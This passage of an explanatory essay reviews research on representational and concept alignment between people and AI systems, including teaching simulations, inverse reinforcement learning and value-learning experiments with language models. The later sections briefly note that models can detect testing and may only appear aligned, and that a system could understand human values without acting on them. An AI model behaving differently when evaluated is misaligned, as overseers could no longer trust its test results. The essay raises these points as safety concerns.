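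The researchers then recruited 480 people online. Some saw a grid of blank cells, and others saw stick-figure dinosaurs arranged by features such as neck length. Participants generally labelled more items correctly when the teacher's grid was closer to their own. They were about as accurate with an error-free teacher whose alignment was 0.3 on the researchers' scale as with a teacher who had an error rate of 40% and an alignment of 0.8.

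However, all the teachers in the experiment were accurate, because testing every combination would have cost too much. The researchers simulated mistakes afterwards by changing some of the correct answers and marking the participants again. Someone who had labelled everything correctly would score about 60% once 40% of the answers had changed. The experiment therefore gives direct evidence that alignment helps people learn, but the trade-off between alignment and accuracy is partly a calculation.

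The benefit also depended on the categories. When each category filled one column of the grid, the correlation between alignment and average accuracy was 0.86 for the dinosaurs but 0.59 for the blank cells. Each correlation is based on only six levels of alignment, and the lower one could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). Some participants ignored the nearest example and filled the grid with tile-like patterns. A teacher may therefore need to know both which items a student finds similar and how the student generalises from examples.

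### One teacher, many students

A teacher can adapt to one student more easily than to a whole class. In another simulation, the teacher knew each student's grid, tried 100 random sets of examples and chose the set that gave the best average result. Students did well when taught alone, but average accuracy fell quickly as the class grew and then levelled off. The researchers drew the students from a varied pool, so larger classes were also more diverse. Diversity probably caused the drop, because in this simulation a second student with an identical grid would need the same examples as the first.

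If no teacher suits every student, a school might match students with teachers who represent things in a similar way. Sucholutsky and colleagues tested this with 1,000 simulated students and 30 simulated teachers. A student passed by labelling at least 45% of the items correctly.

| How students get their teacher | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the top 10% | Share who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 33% | 52% | 9% |
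| Everyone gets the most accurate teacher | 39% | 57% | 20% |
| Matching on accuracy and alignment | 39% | 61% | 23% |
| Best possible assignment | 49% | 71% | 54% |

Matching on alignment did no better on average than giving everyone the most accurate teacher. In three other versions of the simulation, it did better by one or two percentage points. The gains went mainly to the strongest students, while the weakest 10% did about as well either way. The best possible assignment did much better, so the choice of teacher matters a good deal in this simulation, but matching on alignment achieved little of that benefit. The researchers suggest that their estimates of how well each student would learn from each teacher may have been inaccurate.

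They also point out that their simulated students never change how they represent the items, and that each student gets only one lesson. Real teaching often aims to change the student's representation. A chemist teaching the alchemist about rust could choose examples that already make sense to him, but he would learn more in the long run if she first taught him about oxygen.

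## Does a model need human-like representations to learn human values?

People rarely label their values, so an AI system often has to infer them from what people do. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue that what people value depends on the concepts they use, and that a system which ignores those concepts will get the values wrong. Concept alignment is agreement between a person and an AI system on the concepts they use to understand a situation. Suppose a woman waiting to cross a road is standing in the bike lane. She probably hasn't noticed the lane, but an observer who assumes she has might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

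### Inferring values from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to act in ways that score highly on a reward function, which assigns a value to each outcome. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone's actions and looks for the reward function that best explains them. If a man always leaves his spinach uneaten at home, the system can infer that he dislikes it and predict what he will avoid in a restaurant.

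The usual methods assume that the person knows how the world works and plans almost perfectly. But people have limited time, memory and attention, so they plan with a simplified picture of the situation, which Rane and colleagues call a construal.

In the main example, Alice wants coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. She prefers the bakery, but sometimes it is in a courtyard that she can enter only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise the building is unlocked, she goes to the restaurant.

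Suppose an observer watches Alice make three trips. On the first, she can reach both places by street, and she goes to the bakery. On the other two, the bakery is in the closed courtyard, and she goes to the restaurant. For simplicity, assume that she picks her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both places. If she thinks she can reach only one, she always goes there. The table shows how probable the three trips are in each case.

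| Alice's favourite | She knows about the unlocked buildings | She doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Fast food | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

A standard observer assumes that Alice knows about the buildings and uses only the middle column. Starting from even odds, it gives the bakery a 10% chance of being her favourite (0.009 out of 0.09). An observer that treats all four cases as equally likely at the start gives the bakery an 83% chance (0.909 out of 1.09). Without the trip on which she could reach both places, this observer would give the bakery only 36%, because someone who can't see the way in behaves the same whatever she prefers.

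Rane and colleagues also use a result by Luca Viano and others to put an upper bound on how much an observer can lose by ignoring construals. The bound grows with the largest reward and with the gap between the real world and the person's picture of it. It is also proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises this factor from 90 to 9,900. The bound therefore allows enormous losses when the distant future matters, but it doesn't show how large a typical loss is.

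### Do people reason this way?

To find out, the researchers showed 100 people replays of four travellers crossing simple mazes. Some blocks in the mazes had passages through them, which a traveller might not notice. Participants judged whether each traveller knew about the passages and which of two goals the traveller preferred.

In the hardest case, the traveller missed the passages and reached the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. Still, 70% of participants identified the right goal, as did 98% or 99% in the other cases. The answers of a model that inferred both the construal and the reward correlated with people's answers at 0.97, compared with 0.76 for a model that inferred only the reward.

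Those correlations rest on four cases, so they are weak evidence that one model fits better. The instructions also told participants that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who isn't paying attention to the passages. So the experiment shows that people can take another person's concepts into account after a hint, but they may not do so without one. The researchers acknowledge that their model handles a single hand-picked feature, while real situations have countless features that a person might overlook.

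The successful observer in Alice's case also doesn't represent the city as she does. It knows that the buildings are unlocked and allows that she may not know this. An observer with Alice's blind spot would also work out her preference, but it couldn't show her the way to the bakery. The observer needs an accurate model of her concepts, which it can have without sharing them.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue more broadly that people and machines must share concepts before they can share values. A young child may think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and an adult can both want to share the juice equally and still disagree about whether they have. Training an AI system on human feedback may not fix this kind of mismatch, because it adjusts the system's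 behaviour and researchers don't know exactly how it changes the underlying concepts.

### Learning values from feedback

A system can also learn values by acting and finding out what people think of the result. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tests whether human-like representations make this quicker and less harmful. In the experiments, an agent repeatedly picks an action from a list and receives a score for how moral it was. The agent predicts the score of an untried action from the scores of similar ones, and it measures how similar two actions are with a function called a kernel. If stealing a coin scores badly and the kernel treats refusing to pay a taxi driver as similar, the agent will expect the refusal to score badly too.

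The 2023 version used only simulations. The agent chose among 100 actions with morality scores from −3 to 3. The researchers gave it a matrix of the similarities between every pair of actions, which they corrupted by replacing more and more of the underlying scores with random ones. They measured alignment as the correlation between the corrupted and original matrices. Better-aligned agents tended to take fewer immoral actions while learning, with correlations of −0.60 and −0.69 over 4,500 runs for each of two types of agent.

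However, the researchers computed the matrix from the morality scores themselves. The similarity of two actions was 6 minus the difference between their scores. Once an agent finds an action that scores 3, an action with a similarity of 5 to it must score 2, and one with a similarity of 1 must score −2. The aligned agent therefore had most of the answers before it started. The simulation does show that a bad enough matrix is worse than none, because the most misaligned agents did worse than a standard method that ignores similarity.

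### Ten values and 20 language models

Wynn and colleagues presented a much larger version at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2024. It uses a similar simulation, now with 50 actions, but adds human judgments. The researchers wrote a short description of each action, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Pay for a nice cup of coffee at the local cafe". They asked 200 people how similar pairs of actions were, without mentioning morality. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten values, with 20 people per value. This removes the circularity, because the similarity ratings no longer come from the scores that the agent has to learn.

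The researchers then built similarity matrices from 20 language models and gave each one to the same simple learner. The learner had up to 1,000 tries with 25 of the actions, then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback. The table shows how the results correlated with each matrix's alignment with people. If alignment helps, it should correlate positively with average score and negatively with bad choices.

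| Value | Average score while learning | Bad choices while learning | Average score on new actions | Bad choices on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
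| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

Alignment helped with new actions for every value except difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suggest this is because difficulty depends on each person's abilities. For morality, the correlation between alignment and the average score on new actions rose to 0.77 when they measured alignment only on pairs that combined a practised action with a new one. This makes sense, since the learner has to judge new actions by their resemblance to practised ones.

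The evidence that alignment makes the learning itself safer is much weaker. For four values, including morality, better-aligned matrices led to more bad choices during learning. The researchers found that the extra bad choices had ratings just below 50, the cut-off for a bad action, while severely bad choices became rarer. That is a reasonable defence, but the safety claim then depends on how one counts harm.

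The models also cover a narrow range of alignment, with correlations to people's similarity judgments running from 0.06 to 0.40 for GPT-4. The researchers report p-values below 0.0001 even for correlations of about 0.13, which is possible only if they counted individual runs. All 100 runs for a model share one matrix, so the 20 models provide less evidence than those p-values suggest. Another test partly makes up for these weaknesses. As the researchers blended more of the human matrix into each model's matrix, the learner's results improved for every model.

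They also tested whether a matrix unrelated to human judgment, built from the length of each description, would do as well. With the human matrix, the learner averaged 71 out of 100 for morality on new actions and made about 18 bad choices per run. With the length matrix, it averaged 52 and made about 438. But there is little reason to expect length to be closely related to morality. A better comparison would use a matrix that differs from people's judgments in most ways but still groups actions well by how moral they are.

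In all of these tests, the language models supplied only the similarities, and the simple learner made the choices. When the researchers had nine language models make the choices directly, alignment correlated at 0.10 with the average score and −0.16 with immoral actions. Most models averaged less than one immoral choice, and none averaged more than three, which left little room for improvement. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to the models' earlier training on human preferences.

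### From "necessary" to "helpful"

The 2023 version of *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* calls representational alignment "a necessary condition for achieving value alignment". In the 2024 version, Wynn and colleagues no longer claim it is necessary and instead call it "helpful (although not sufficient)". Sucholutsky and Griffiths still call it a prerequisite in their 2024 programme statement, citing the 2023 version.

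Muttenthaler and colleagues disagree in the framework paper, even though Sucholutsky and Griffiths co-wrote it. They write that representational alignment is neither required for aligned outputs nor a guarantee of them. Part of the conflict comes from the term "value alignment" itself. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found that definitions of the term vary and are often shallow.

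The framework paper is right if value alignment means producing outputs that people approve of, but representations matter far more if it means learning from little feedback, with few harmful mistakes, and coping with new situations. An agent with no sense of similarity could try all 50 actions, remember the scores and then choose as well as anyone. But it would have to steal the coin and cheat the taxi driver to learn that both are wrong, and its list of scores would be useless for a 51st action. Muttenthaler and colleagues also accept that representations matter for learning, since they say that a system's initial representations constrain what it will learn to output.

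The representation only has to group actions in a way that tracks the value being learned. In the simulation, the ideal matrix grouped actions by moral score alone, so it would treat rescuing a swimmer and donating a kidney as almost the same action if their scores were close, though most people would call them quite different. The evidence therefore supports the claim that human-like representations are helpful for learning human values, but not that they are necessary. GPT-4's results also fit poorly with the claim that they are necessary, because it made very few immoral choices even though its similarity judgments matched people's only loosely.

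### The case for looking inside models

Muttenthaler and colleagues also argue that representations matter even when a model behaves well, because good outputs in a limited test can't show whether the model will stay aligned or only appears aligned under those conditions. This worry has become more pressing because recent models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. The abstract of the ICLR talk *Confronting the challenges of comparing human and machine cognition* adds that memorisation can't easily produce misleading results in comparisons of representations.

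Such comparisons may or may not look inside a model, depending on how researchers make them. Wynn and colleagues built the GPT models' similarity matrices by asking the models how related two actions were. Those ratings are also outputs, and a model that behaves differently when tested could give different ratings too. Comparing activations avoids that problem, but leaves the earlier problem of choosing a measure.

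### Knowing human values without acting on them

The most serious objection is that a system may represent human values accurately and still not act on them. In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions might still not carry them out.

Wynn and colleagues' learner shows how this could happen. It avoids immoral actions because they programmed it to seek high scores. If they had reversed the sign of every score, the learner would have used the same human-like matrix to seek the worst actions, and a better matrix would have helped it find them. In a milder case from their own results, the matrices that helped the learner with morality also helped it learn what makes a person popular, and a system that pursued popularity above all could behave very badly.

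*Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a more modest reason to want human-like representations. If an AI system's representation of the world overlaps with ours, it may be easier to find the parts that correspond to human values, though someone would still have to make the system act on those values.

Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work by Andy Zou and others, who look for dimensions in a model's representations that relate to honesty and manipulate them to make the model more honest. The method relies on the model already representing something about honesty, but that representation isn't enough to make the model honest, or the intervention would be unnecessary. Muttenthaler and colleagues similarly suggest that representational alignment might at least prepare a model for more targeted interventions.

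### Risks of making models more human-like

Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that if a model has more human-like representations, its output may be harder to recognise as a machine's. Some of the strange mistakes that now distinguish models from people would disappear, which would help a company that wants a reliable assistant but also a fraudster who wants to pass as someone's colleague.

Developers must also decide whose representations to copy. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that developers may make this choice without realising it and so build in biases. In Wynn and colleagues' study, the value ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States. The researchers say that these ratings don't represent everyone's views and that nobody should use them to judge whether a model is safe or moral. They also averaged the ratings for each action, so if half the raters had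 given an action 90 and the other half 10, the agent would have learned a score of 50, which no rater had given.
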